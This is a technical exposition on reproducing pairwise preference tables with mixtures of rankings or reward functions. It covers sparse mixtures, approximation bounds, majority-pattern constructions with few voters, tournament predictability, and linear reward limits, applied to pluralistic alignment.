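Everyone in the first population ranks b in the middle. In the second population, half the people rank b first and half rank it last. If each person voted for their first choice, b would get no votes in the first population and would tie for the lead in the second.

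The average position of b is the same in both. An option's position in a ranking is one more than the number of options above it, so its average position is

$$1 + \sum_{j \ne b} p_{jb}.$$

A pairwise table therefore determines every option's average position, but generally not how many people put it first.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* accepts this limitation. It aims to find any set of reward functions that matches the annotators' shares, not to recover their actual preferences. But the choice of set could affect what users see. For example, the paper proposes training a separate language model on each reward function, then picking one at random, according to the weights, to answer each request. If each model always gave the response its function ranks highest, a system based on one population in the table would never give response b, while a system based on the other would give it half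 the time, even though both sets of functions match the annotators' shares perfectly.

### Limits on what the rankings could be

We can't generally work out the weight of a ranking from the table, but we can find the range it must lie in. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) does this with two linear programs, which find the largest and smallest total weight a chosen set of rankings can have under the matching equations. The set can be a single ranking, or all the rankings that put a particular option first.

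For the 60% cycle, we can find the ranges by hand:

| | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of bca (the same for abc and cab) | 20% | 40% |
| Weight of acb (the same for bac and cba) | 0% | 20% |
| People who rank b first | 20% | 40% |

The rankings abc, bca and cab have a total weight of 80%. Both abc and cab place a above b, and only 60% prefer a to b, so at least 20% must hold bca. At most 40% can hold it, since only 40% prefer b to a. The limits on first choices follow from this. At least 20% rank b first, because everyone who holds bca does, and at most 40% do, because everyone who ranks b first prefers it to a.

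The ranges are wider for the evenly split table. Any one ranking could have a weight from 0% to 50%, and the rankings that put any given option first could have a total weight in the same range.

In the worst case, solving these programs is at least as hard as testing whether the table can be reproduced, because a range exists only if some mixture matches the table.

Asking people to choose from all three options at once would settle the matter for three options. Sher and colleagues give a formula for each ranking's weight. For abc, it is

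$$w_{abc} = \Pr(b \text{ chosen from } \{b, c\}) - \Pr(b \text{ chosen from } \{a, b, c\}).$$

The difference is the share of people who choose b over c but switch to a when it is available, and only people with the ranking abc do that. The formula gives 50% − 0% = 50% for the population of abc and cba, and 50% − 50% = 0% for the population of bac and cab.

Sher and colleagues prove that with four or more options, we can't always recover the mix of rankings in a population, even if we know what people choose from every possible menu. For example, suppose half of one population holds abcd and half holds badc, while half of another holds abdc and half holds bacd. In both populations, everyone prefers a and b to c and d, half prefer a to b, and half prefer c to d, so the choices from every menu are the same. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, which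 we can find out only by following the same person across choices.

### The sparsest mixture

When many mixtures match, one can choose the *sparsest*, the one with the fewest rankings. Jagabathula and Shah (2009) justify this in *Inferring Rankings Using Constrained Sensing* by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Farias and colleagues apply the idea to retailers, who know what customers bought but not how each customer ranks the products.

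The sparsest mixture is guaranteed to be the true one if two conditions hold. The *signature condition* requires each ranking in the true mixture to have a preference, i over j, that none of the others share. That ranking's weight then appears in the table as the share p_ij. The *linear independence condition* requires that multiplying the weights by small integers, not all zero, and adding the results never gives zero. In particular, no two different groups of rankings can have the same total weight.

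Under these conditions, a simple procedure recovers the mixture from the shares, starting with the smallest. If a share equals the sum of some weights already found, those rankings hold the preference. If it doesn't, it must be the weight of a new ranking. Suppose the true mixture is 53% abcd, 30% badc and 17% cdba. The procedure sees only the shares:

| Share | Preferences with that share | Conclusion |
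|---|---|---|
| 17% | c over a, c over b, d over a, d over b | A first ranking, with weight 17% |
| 30% | d over c | A second ranking, with weight 30% |
| 47% | b over a | 17% + 30% |
| 53% | a over b | A third ranking, with weight 53% |
| 70% | c over d | 17% + 53% |
| 83% | a over c, a over d, b over c, b over d | 30% + 53% |

The preferences that belong to each weight form the rankings cdba, badc and abcd. Infinitely many other mixtures match the same table, but they all use at least four rankings. For instance, we could move equal amounts of weight from abcd and badc to abdc and bacd.

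For pairwise data, the guarantee covers only very small mixtures. Farias and colleagues prove that if the rankings and weights are random, both conditions almost certainly hold for large n, provided the number of rankings grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. The signature condition is what limits the number of rankings. Among K random rankings, the chance that a given ranking orders a given pair differently from all the others is 1/2^(K−1). A hundred options have 4,950 pairs, so each ranking has about ten signatures on average in a mixture of ten rankings, but only 0.3 in a mixture of 15.

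The usual shortcut for finding sparse solutions, minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute values, doesn't help either. In many problems this gives the solution with the fewest non-zero weights, and a linear program can do it quickly. Here the weights of every mixture add up to 1, so minimizing the sum doesn't favor mixtures with fewer rankings.

### When the sparsest mixture is wrong

The sparsest mixture that matches a table of pairwise preferences can make a population with unrelated opinions look like two opposing camps. Suppose everyone prefers a and b to c and d, 60% prefer a to b, and 60% prefer c to d. If the last two preferences are independent, the population is 36% abcd, 24% abdc, 24% bacd and 16% badc. The sparsest mixture with the same pairwise preferences is 60% abcd and 40% badc, which makes the two independent preferences perfectly correlated.

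Jagabathula and Shah use the same four rankings to show that any mixture of all four can be matched by a mixture of at most three. They also show that the sparsest mixture may not be unique. An equal mixture of abcd and badc produces the same table as an equal mixture of abdc and bacd, and both use two rankings. Jagabathula and Shah work with the shares of people who put each option in each position, but the example also works for pairs.

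Several mixtures often tie for sparsest. Almost every table needs the maximum number of rankings, and the reduction always leads to a mixture with at most that many, so for these tables any mixture that we can't reduce further is a sparsest one. The 60% cycle has three sparsest mixtures. Each gives 20% to each of abc, bca and cab, then divides the remaining 40% equally between one of these rankings and its reverse. The share of people who rank b first is 20% in one of these mixtures and 40% in the other two. Those are also the lowest and highest shares in any exact mixture, so requiring the sparsest doesn't narrow the range.

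Even when a mixture of a few rankings matches the true shares exactly, a small sampling error usually produces a table that no mixture of so few rankings can match. Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2010), in *Sparse Choice Models*, therefore look for a sparse mixture that comes close to the data.

*Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* tested whether such a search can find real groups from a pairwise table alone. Each simulated population had 1,000 rankings of 12 options, scattered around two to four distinct central rankings. When each ranking differed from its group's central ranking on at most one of the 66 pairs, the closest mixture with the right number of rankings recovered the group sizes almost exactly, including for four groups of 25% each. When rankings could differ on up to four pairs, the best mixture found within four hours for four equal groups had weights of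 38%, 25%, 25% and 11%.

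## How many rankings does an approximate match need?

Almost every table on 100 options needs 4,951 rankings for an exact match. If errors of about 5 percentage points on a typical pair are acceptable, 100 rankings are enough for any reproducible table, even one on a million options.

### Drawing rankings at random

Suppose some mixture reproduces a table. We draw k rankings from it at random with replacement, choosing ranking r with probability w_r each time, and give each draw a weight of 1/k. This is like polling k people for their full rankings.

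Each drawn ranking places i above j with probability p_ij. The number that do so has a binomial distribution with variance k p_ij(1 − p_ij). If p̂_ij is the share among the drawn rankings, its expected squared error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_{ij} - p_{ij})^2\big] = \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

Evenly split pairs have the largest expected error. A pair that splits 90% to 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09/k, and a unanimous pair has no error, because every ranking in the mixture orders it the same way.

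Since the bound holds for every pair, it also holds for the average over all pairs. The draws can't all be worse than average, so at least one set of k rankings has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), however many options there are. The errors on different pairs are related, because the same rankings determine all of them, but this doesn't affect the average.

For example, we can draw three rankings from Jane's mixture of abc, bca and cab:

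| Draw | Probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Three different rankings | 6/27 | 0 |
| Two the same, one different | 18/27 | 2/27 |
| All three the same | 3/27 | 6/27 |

The expected error is 2/27, or about 0.074, slightly below the limit of 1/12. The best draw matches the table exactly.

The square root of the average squared error, called the *root-mean-square error*, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the shares. For the best draw of k rankings, it is at most 1/(2√k), so halving this bound takes four times as many rankings. With 25 rankings the error is at most 10 percentage points, and with 100 it is at most 5.

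### The theorem for reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* applies this argument to annotators. It calls a set of reward functions *ε-pairwise calibrated* if the share of functions that prefer one response to another is close to the share of annotators who do, with an average squared difference of at most ε over randomly drawn prompts and pairs of responses from a base language model. It proves that for every ε above 0, some set of about 1/(4ε) reward functions is ε-pairwise calibrated. The proof draws that many annotators at random, rounding up, and weights their reward functions equally.

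Because ε is a squared error, ε = 0.05 allows a root-mean-square error of 22 percentage points, and five functions are enough to achieve that. An error of 5 points corresponds to ε = 0.0025, which takes 100 functions.

The theorem helps most when one set of functions has to cover many prompts. An exact match on a million prompts with five responses each could need ten million and one functions, but 100 functions can achieve a root-mean-square error of 5 percentage points across all the prompts. The proof assumes that a single reward function can express everything a sampled annotator prefers, on every prompt.

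Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues (2022), in *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests*, had already used random draws to prove a bound of the same order for rankings. Both results are cases of the *approximate Carathéodory theorem*, by which a few corners of a solid are enough to approximate any point in it. The number of corners needed depends on the solid's size relative to the allowed error, but not on its number of dimensions. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2015), in *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond*, trace the earliest version to Novikoff in 1962.

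### Limiting the error on every pair

Even when the average error is small, the errors on some pairs can be large. With a root-mean-square error of 5 points, up to a quarter of the pairs could be off by 10 points or more. If preferences were evenly split on all 4,950 pairs of 100 options, a random draw of 100 rankings would be off by more than 10 points on about 170 pairs.

To control the worst pair, we need to know how often large errors occur. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that a random share misses its true value by δ or more:

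$$\Pr\big(|\hat p_{ij} - p_{ij}| \ge \delta\big) \le 2e^{-2k\delta^2}.$$

The probability that at least one pair misses by this much can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is at most n(n−1)e^(−2kδ²). If this is below 1, some draw must keep every share within δ. That happens when

$$k > \frac{\ln\big(n(n-1)\big)}{2\delta^2}.$$

Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2021), in *Light RUMs*, prove a bound of this kind for choices from menus of any limited size, including pairs. For 100 options, the two bounds give the following numbers:

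| Error allowed | Rankings that keep the root-mean-square error within it | Rankings that keep every pair within it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | about 460 |
| 5 points | 100 | about 1,840 |
| 2 points | 625 | about 11,500 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | about 46,000 |

The last two numbers in the right-hand column are useless, because 4,951 rankings can match the pairwise preferences exactly. With 100 options, random draws improve on the exact bound only if we allow an error of more than about 3 points on the worst pair. For an error of 5 points, they improve on it only with 58 or more options.

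For large problems, an approximate match needs far fewer rankings than the bound for an exact match. With 10,000 options, that bound is almost 50 million rankings, but about 3,700 can keep every share within 5 percentage points. For the million prompts with five responses each, about 3,360 reward functions can match all ten million pairs equally closely.

These numbers are enough to guarantee that a good draw exists, but they don't guarantee that a random draw is likely to be good. In the 5-point case, drawing about 920 more rankings, about 2,760 in total, reduces the probability of failure to at most 1%.

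*Light RUMs* also tests random draws on a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The test is stricter than matching pairs because it compares the choices people would make from every possible menu. With 50 rankings, the error averaged less than 10 percentage points across menus. It took 230 rankings to bring the error on the worst menu below 10 points. The errors were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rankings, as the theory predicts.

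Large menus can require many more rankings than pairs do. Suppose that people rank 100 options at random. An equal mix of one ranking and its reverse would match every pair exactly. On the full menu, however, each option is the first choice of 1% of people. Ten rankings have at most ten different first choices, so at least 90 of the options would never be chosen.

### When a few rankings are not enough

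A single ranking gives every pair a share of 0 or 1, so its error on a pair is at least the size of the minority. If every pair splits 70% to 30%, the error is at least 30 points. It is exactly 30 only if the ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, which is impossible if the majorities form a cycle. In Jane's table, the minority is always one-third, but the best single ranking has a root-mean-square error of 47 points instead of 33.

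With k equally weighted rankings, every share is a multiple of 1/k. Five rankings can produce shares of 40% or 60%, but not 50%, so they miss an evenly split pair by at least 10 points. For any k, there is a reproducible table whose shares all lie halfway between two multiples of 1/k, and k equally weighted rankings miss each of those shares by at least 1/(2k). Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points therefore takes at least ten such rankings.

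Unequal weights avoid this rounding problem. If everyone holds either one ranking or its reverse, two rankings with the right weights match the table exactly, whatever the split. Other tables need many rankings even when any weights are allowed.

Alon proved that for any majority pattern on n options, some mixture of rankings gives every majority a share of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{16\sqrt{n}}.$$

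Some majority patterns, though, need on the order of n/log n rankings. If a table has one of these patterns and each majority exceeds one half by at least 1/(16√n), any mixture that misses every share by less than 1/(16√n) must have the same majorities. It therefore also needs on the order of n/log n rankings. With δ = 1/(16√n), n equals 1/(256δ²), so the number of rankings must grow at least as fast as 1/δ², up to a logarithmic factor.

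The root-mean-square error has a lower bound of the same order. A mixture whose error is well below 1/(16√n) must get nearly all the majorities right, and there are too many majority patterns for small mixtures to match every one that closely. So for some tables no choice of rankings can do much better than random draws, although for others a careful choice can do far better.

### Finding the rankings

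The sampling argument proves that a small mixture exists but doesn't show how to find it from a pairwise table alone. A researcher who has people's individual rankings can draw 100 of them, but one who has only the table would first need a mixture to draw from, and finding an exact one is NP-hard.

Mirrokni and colleagues avoid this problem by building an approximation one corner at a time, without randomness and without first finding an exact mixture. *Revisiting the Approximate Carathéodory Problem via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm* (Combettes, 2019) does the same with a simpler method. For a pairwise table, this method works much like column generation, but it gives every comparison points according to how far the current mixture falls short of the required share, and it adds each new ranking with a small weight. The number of steps is of the same order as in the sampling argument, but each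 step requires solving a linear ordering problem.

Both papers give better bounds for points well inside a solid, but these don't help with pairwise tables. The bounds depend on the square of the ratio between the solid's outer radius and the point's distance from the boundary. Even at the centre of the linear ordering polytope, that square is at least three times the number of pairs, which is more rankings than an exact match needs.

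Finding a mixture with a small *average* error is easier. Almanza and colleagues give an algorithm that finds, for any table, a mixture whose average error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible. For any fixed tolerance, the running time is polynomial in the number of options. We can then draw rankings from this mixture to get one with fewer rankings.

This is consistent with the hardness theorem. In the game between the critic and the defender, averaging the error limits how many points the critic can put on any one pair, so a ranking whose score is close to the maximum is good enough, and a known algorithm can find one in polynomial time. If the goal is to minimize the error on the worst pair, the critic can concentrate the points on a few pairs, and Almanza and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (Chierichetti,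 Giacchini and colleagues, 2023) extends the algorithm for average error to larger menus of a fixed size.

The running time of the polynomial-time algorithm can grow exponentially with the inverse square of the tolerance, and Almanza and colleagues don't expect it to be efficient in practice. For their experiments, they instead used a form of column generation with a heuristic search for new rankings. They also tried several ways of limiting the mixture to ten rankings, and two of these methods approximated all of their tables well.

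### Tables that no mixture can reproduce

If a table lies outside the polytope, adding rankings can't reduce the error below the table's distance from the nearest reproducible table. Suppose the nearest reproducible table has shares q_ij, and we draw k rankings from a mixture that matches it. The expected squared error on each pair is then

$$(q_{ij} - p_{ij})^2 + \frac{q_{ij}(1-q_{ij})}{k}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. For the cycle of 70% majorities, three rankings give an error of 3.3 points, and adding more can't reduce it.

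Real tables can be much closer to the polytope. In Almanza and colleagues' experiments, the fitted mixtures had an average error of at most about 0.1 percentage points on every table. For tables like these, nearly all of the error in a mixture of 100 randomly drawn rankings would come from using so few rankings, not from the table's distance from the polytope.

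## How many rankings does it take to produce a given pattern of majorities?

A *majority pattern* (a *tournament*, in graph theory) lists the winner of every pair but not the size of each majority. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that any majority pattern can arise from simple majority votes among voters with consistent rankings. So if no mixture of rankings can reproduce a table of pairwise preferences, the reason is the sizes of its majorities, not which option wins each pair.

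In this section each voter holds one ranking and has one vote, and several voters can hold the same ranking.

### McGarvey's construction

McGarvey used two voters for each pair. To make i beat j, the first voter ranks i, then j, then the other options in any order. The second ranks the other options in reverse order, then i, then j. Both prefer i to j, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. For the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, this gives six voters:

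| Majority wanted | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | abc | cab |
| b over c | bca | abc |
| c over a | cab | bca |

Each of Jane's three rankings appears twice, so every step of the cycle wins by four votes to two.

With n options, the construction takes n(n−1) voters. Every majority wins by two votes, because all but two of the voters cancel out on each pair. With ten options, 90 voters split 46 to 44 on every pair, and with a hundred options, 9,900 voters split 4,951 to 4,949.

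### Getting by with fewer voters

Stearns reduced the number to n + 2 in 1959. *A Note on the Voting Problem* (Fiol, 2012) improved this slightly for patterns without ties. The smallest number of voters that produces such a pattern is always odd. If an even number produces it, every winner leads by at least two votes, so removing any one voter doesn't change a winner.

Fiol's method adds two options at a time, using two more voters each time. Suppose an odd number of voters already produce the right majorities among the old options, and we want to add a and b, with a beating b. A bare majority of these voters put b at the top and a at the bottom, and the others do the opposite. Then b beats every other option by one vote, and a loses to every other option by one vote. The two new voters rank the old options in opposite orders, so their votes on those options cancel out. We can insert a and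 b into the new voters' rankings so that both voters agree on exactly the results that need to change, and their two votes overturn each of those one-vote majorities.

The method can start from any set of options whose majorities form no cycle, since one voter is enough for those. To find such a set, we put the option with the most wins first, keep only the options it beats, and repeat. Each option chosen beats at least half of the others remaining, so 100 options give a set of at least seven. Starting with six of them and adding the other 94 in pairs takes 95 voters.

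The number of voters can be reduced further because two voters can settle many pairs at once. In *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, Erdös and Moser considered two groups of options, A and B, where everything in A should beat everything in B. One voter ranks the options in A and then those in B. The other also ranks A above B, but reverses the order within each group. Their votes agree on every pair between the groups and cancel out on every pair within a group. The same two voters can do this for several pairs of groups at once, as long as no option is in more than one group.

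Erdös and Moser proved that while a large pattern still has many unsettled pairs, two more voters can settle a number of them of order n log n. A pattern on n options has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the number of voters needed is at most of order n/log n. But the constant in their proof is more than 100,000, so Fiol's method needs fewer voters for any realistic list of options.

Counting shows that no method can do better than this order. Stearns made the argument in 1959, and it takes only a few lines. Each voter chooses one of n! rankings, so m voters can vote in at most (n!)^m ways. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns without ties, one for each choice of winners. If m voters can produce them all, then

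$$m \ge \frac{n(n-1)}{2\log_2(n!)},$$

and the right-hand side grows like n/(2 log₂ n). For 100 options it is 9.4. The smallest number of voters is always odd, so some pattern on 100 options needs at least 11 voters, and none needs more than 95.

Allowing unequal weights barely reduces the number of rankings needed. If we fix nine rankings of 100 options and vary their weights freely, we get at most about 2⁸⁴ patterns. All choices of nine rankings together give fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ of the 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ possible patterns. So some patterns need at least ten different rankings, whatever their weights.

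### How large the majorities can be

The *predictability* of a pattern is the largest size its smallest majority can have in any crowd that produces the pattern. If a pattern's predictability is 60%, some crowd can produce it with at least 60% of people agreeing with each majority, but no crowd can reach 61% for all of them.

Shepardson and Tovey introduced predictability in 2009 and described it as a version of the game between the critic and the defender. In this version, the critic picks one of the majorities, and the defender wins by picking a ranking that agrees with it. If the defender draws the ranking from a mixture, the chance of winning is at least the smallest share of the mixture that agrees with any one majority. The predictability is therefore the highest chance of winning the defender can guarantee.

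By the minimax theorem, the defender can guarantee a chance s if and only if, for every way of distributing weight among the majorities, some single ranking agrees with majorities carrying at least a fraction s of the total weight. We therefore only have to find one such ranking for each set of weights, rather than construct a mixture.

Any ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of the weight. Alon proved that some ranking always agrees with at least

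$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{16\sqrt{n}}.$$

The extra term arises because an option's wins and losses against a randomly chosen set of options rarely cancel exactly, just as n coin tosses usually produce a surplus of around √n heads or tails. By collecting options whose surpluses have the same sign, Alon found two groups such that the weight on the first group's wins over the second exceeds the weight on its losses by at least 1/(8√n) of the total weight. A ranking that puts the first group above the second and is otherwise random gains half of that surplus, on average.

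The minimax step turns this into Alon's result that some mixture makes each majority exceed one half by at least 1/(16√n). Alon also showed that drawing 1,024 n ln n voters at random from such a mixture is enough to keep at least half of this excess on every pair. If the pattern leaves some pairs undecided and compares each option with at most d others, the excess is of order 1/√d, regardless of the number of options.

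For almost every pattern, no mixture can do better than this, apart from the constant. Suppose some mixture gives every majority a share of at least s. Its rankings then agree, on average, with at least a fraction s of the majorities, so at least one ranking agrees with that many. But de la Vega proved in 1983 that for almost every large pattern, the fraction of majorities that any ranking agrees with is at most 1/2 plus a term of order 1/√n.

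Suppose we toss a fair coin to pick the winner of each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 options. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given ranking agrees with at least 60% of the results is at most e^(−9,990). There are about e^(5,912) rankings, so the probability that any of them agrees with that many results is at most about e^(−4,078). A mixture that gave every winner a 60% majority would have to include at least one such ranking, so almost certainly no mixture can produce those majorities.

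Such a table satisfies all the triangle inequalities, since three shares of 60% add up to only 1.8, below the limit of 2. With many options, the triangle inequalities can therefore miss nearly every unreproducible table of this kind. They allow majorities of two-thirds in any pattern. The same calculation limits the majorities in a typical pattern to about 57.7% with 1,000 options and 52.9% with 10,000.

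### Predictability in small patterns

No pattern has a predictability strictly between 2/3 and 1. If the majorities form no cycle, one ranking agrees with all of them, and the predictability is 1. If they do form a cycle, the shortest one has three options. Suppose it had four or more and began with a beating b and b beating c. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a shorter cycle. If a beats c, leaving out b gives a shorter cycle. Both contradict the cycle being the shortest. The majorities in a cycle of three can't all exceed 2/3, so the predictability is at most 2/3.

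Shepardson and Tovey proved that 2/3 and 1 are the only possible values with up to seven options. Gilboa had found a pattern on 54 options with a value below 2/3 and asked whether one with fewer options existed. The smallest such pattern has eight options. *A smallest tournament graph that cannot be the result of 2/3-majority voting* uses the game and its linear program to find and check the example.

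The example depends on 20 of the 28 pairs, which Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger (2013), in *Realizing Small Tournaments Through Few Permutations*, list as a matrix. With the options relabelled a to h, the majorities are:

| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | c, d |
| b | d, e |
| c | e, f |
| d | e, f, g |
| e | a, g, h |
| f | a, b, g |
| g | b, c, h |
| h | d, f |

The ranking a, b, c, h, d, e, f, g agrees with 13 of the 20 preferences, and no ranking agrees with more. In any mixture, the shares of rankings that agree with each of the 20 preferences therefore average at most 13/20, or 65%. Some mixture gives all 20 exactly that share, so the predictability is 13/20. The preferences on the other eight pairs can be in either direction.

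### What three voters can produce

Three voters can't produce this pattern. Each of the 20 majorities would need at least two votes, or 40 in total, but each ranking agrees with at most 13 of the majorities, so three rankings provide at most 39.

Eggermont and colleagues checked all the small patterns by computer, counting two patterns as the same if they differ only in the names of the options. Three voters can produce all 456 patterns on seven options and all but 96 on eight. Each of those 96 contains the 20 majorities above. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) extends the count to ten and eleven options.

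| Options | Patterns | Patterns that three voters can't produce | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 456 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 6,880 | 96 | 1.4% |
| 9 | 191,536 | 17,674 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | 2,830,464 | 29.1% |
| 11 | 903,753,248 | 521,128,000 | 57.7% |

Three voters give every majority at least two-thirds of the votes, so they can only produce patterns with a predictability of at least 2/3. Shepardson and Tovey asked whether three voters can produce every pattern that meets this threshold. They can when there are at most nine options. However, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found exactly 1,013 patterns on ten options that have a predictability of 2/3 but that three voters can't produce.

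The reason is that a mixture can divide its weight into any fractions, while three voters can only divide it into thirds. An example on 11 options shows the difference. Number the options from 0 to 10 around a circle, and let each option beat the ones that are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 places ahead of it. These six rankings, which move around the circle in equal steps, give every majority exactly four votes out of six:

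| Step | Rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 place | 10, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 1 place | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 places | 7, 9, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 1, 3, 5 |
| 2 places | 8, 10, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| 3 places | 2, 5, 8, 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10 |
| 3 places | 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8, 0 |

Three voters could produce the same shares only if their rankings gave every majority exactly two votes. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan confirmed in three independent ways that no such rankings exist. Five voters are enough to produce the same majorities, because removing any one of the six voters leaves every majority ahead by 4 to 1 or 3 to 2.

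Of the 2.8 million ten-option patterns that three voters can't produce, all but the 1,013 exceptions have a predictability below 2/3. The linear program that computes predictability therefore detects nearly all of these patterns without searching for whole voters.

### What five voters can produce

With five voters, every majority has at least three votes, so the threshold is a predictability of 60%. The gap between fractions and whole voters is wider here. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found a pattern strictly above the threshold that five voters can't produce. It is a *Paley tournament* on 43 options, numbered from 0 to 42, in which option i beats option j if j − i leaves the same remainder as a non-zero square when divided by 43.

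For any two of the 903 majorities in this pattern, some relabelling of the options turns one into the other and leaves the pattern unchanged. The critic therefore can't do better than to pick a majority uniformly at random, so the predictability is the fraction of majorities that the best ranking agrees with, which is 543/903, or about 60.1%.

With five voters, each of the 903 majorities requires at least three votes, for a total of at least 3 × 903 = 2,709. A single ranking can agree with at most 543 of the majorities, so five rankings supply at most 5 × 543 = 2,715 votes. Because these totals differ by only six, at least two of the five rankings must agree with 542 or 543 majorities.

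Cycles of three rule out every such pair of voters. At most two of the five voters can disagree with each step of a cycle, so there can be at most six disagreements across the three steps. Every voter must disagree with at least one step, which accounts for five of the six, so at most one voter can disagree with two steps of the same cycle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan searched the more than 1.6 billion rankings that agree with 542 or 543 majorities and found that, for any two of them, there is a cycle in which each disagrees with two steps.

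According to the same paper, the smallest pattern that five voters can't produce has between 12 and 38 options. For each of the 521 million 11-option patterns that three voters can't produce, the paper found five voters who can, which gives the lower limit.

The upper limit of 38 comes from counting balanced patterns, in which every option wins as close as possible to half of its comparisons. If we know four voters' rankings and how many wins each option should have, the fifth voter decides only the pairs on which the other four split evenly, and the option this voter ranks last wins none of those. We can therefore identify an option to put last, remove it, and repeat, so there is at most one way to complete the pattern. This limits how many balanced patterns five voters can produce. On 38 options, more balanced patterns exist than five voters can produce, although the argument doesn't identify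 one that they can't. The same argument shows that seven voters can't produce some pattern on 63 options, and 21 voters can't produce some pattern on 277.

A companion paper, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026), narrows the range for five voters to between 13 and 22. It uses a search that inserts one option at a time into five partial rankings and backtracks as soon as a majority doesn't match the pattern. The search uses the pattern's symmetries to skip cases that differ only by a relabelling.

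The first target was the Paley tournament on 23 options. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reports that a general-purpose logic solver found no answer for this pattern in six weeks. The new search showed in 22 hours on a laptop that five voters can't produce it, and a separate program checked a formal proof of the result. The argument for 43 options doesn't work here because the predictability is 7/11, about 63.6%, which leaves 46 votes to spare instead of six.

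In the 23-option pattern, every option beats exactly 11 others, and for any two options, exactly five others lose to both. There are 37 patterns with this balance, most of which have no symmetry, and five voters can't produce any of them. Deleting one option from some of these patterns gave eight 22-option patterns that five voters can't produce either, and reversing one majority in one of those gave a ninth. But if we reverse any single majority in the 23-option Paley tournament, five voters can produce the result.

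Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed that five voters can produce every pattern on 12 options, even if every majority must be exactly 3 to 2. With 19 options, that stricter requirement can't always be met. Five voters can produce the Paley tournament of that size, but only if at least one majority is larger than 3 to 2.

### What a fixed number of voters rules out

A fixed number of voters cannot produce most large patterns of majorities, because as alternatives are added, the number of patterns grows much faster than the number of ways to vote.

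With three voters, there is always a large set of options among which the majorities form no cycle. By a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, any two rankings of n options place at least √n of them in the same order or in opposite orders. If the first two voters rank these options in the same order, they form the majority on every pair, and if they rank them in opposite orders, the third voter decides every pair. Either way, the majorities follow a single ranking. With a million options, three voters therefore always produce a set of at least 1,000 with no cycle. Erdős and Moser's bounds imply that some patterns on a million options have no such set larger than 39.

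A second restriction is on the size of *dominating sets*. A set of options is dominating if every option outside it loses to at least one option inside it. In a random pattern, the smallest dominating set grows with the logarithm of the number of options. But with a fixed number of voters, its size is bounded however many options there are. It has at most three options with three voters, and at most twelve with five. So if, for every three options, some other option beats all three, three voters can't have produced the pattern.

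Bachmeier and colleagues used this fact to construct a pattern that five voters cannot produce. For any twelve options in it, another option beats them all. The pattern is also a Paley tournament and has more than 600 million options, although 22 are now known to be enough.

Ai and Yi (2026), in *The maximum domination number of k-majority tournaments*, showed that the limit for m voters is of order m log m. Mathematicians had known since 2006 that it was at least of order m/log m and at most of order m log m. Ai and Yi raised the lower bound to match the upper one by constructing patterns that need dominating sets of order m log m.

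A similar result applies directly to pairwise tables, with no limit on the number of rankings. Ai and Yi report that for any ε > 0, every electorate has a set of O(1/ε²) options that works as follows. For each option outside the set, the set contains a member that at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of voters prefer to that option. Every reproducible table must therefore have such a set, and the bound on the set's size does not depend on how many options the table covers.

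## What changes when the reward functions are limited in form?

The results so far allow any of the n! rankings to appear in a mixture. A particular class of reward functions may be able to produce only some of them. The tables that mixtures from that class can reproduce then form a smaller polytope inside the linear ordering polytope.

Each ranking that the reward functions cannot produce makes some tables of pairwise shares impossible to reproduce. If everyone holds such a ranking, all the shares are 0 or 1, and no mixture of other rankings can match them or come arbitrarily close.

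### Linear rewards

A linear reward function scores each option by a weighted sum of its *features*, which are numbers that describe the option. The weights can differ from person to person. With one feature, such as the length of a response, only the sign of the weight affects the ranking, so people rank responses either from longest to shortest or the reverse. If 70% prefer longer responses, the longer response gets 70% in every pair, so a single number determines the whole table of pairwise preferences.

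With two features, the options are points in a plane. A person's weights define a direction, and the person ranks the options by how far they lie in that direction. As the direction turns through a full circle, each pair of options swaps places twice. If no two pairs swap at the same moment, this gives n(n−1) rankings of n options. For four options, that is 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, found the number for any number of features, d. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), it satisfies

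$$Q(n+1, d) = Q(n, d) + n\,Q(n, d-1),$$

starting from Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(n, 1) = 2. The second term counts the rankings that a new option adds. For each of the n old options, some weights make the new option tie with it. These weights form a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions, which the old options divide into Q(n, d−1) pieces. Each piece splits one region of weights into two.

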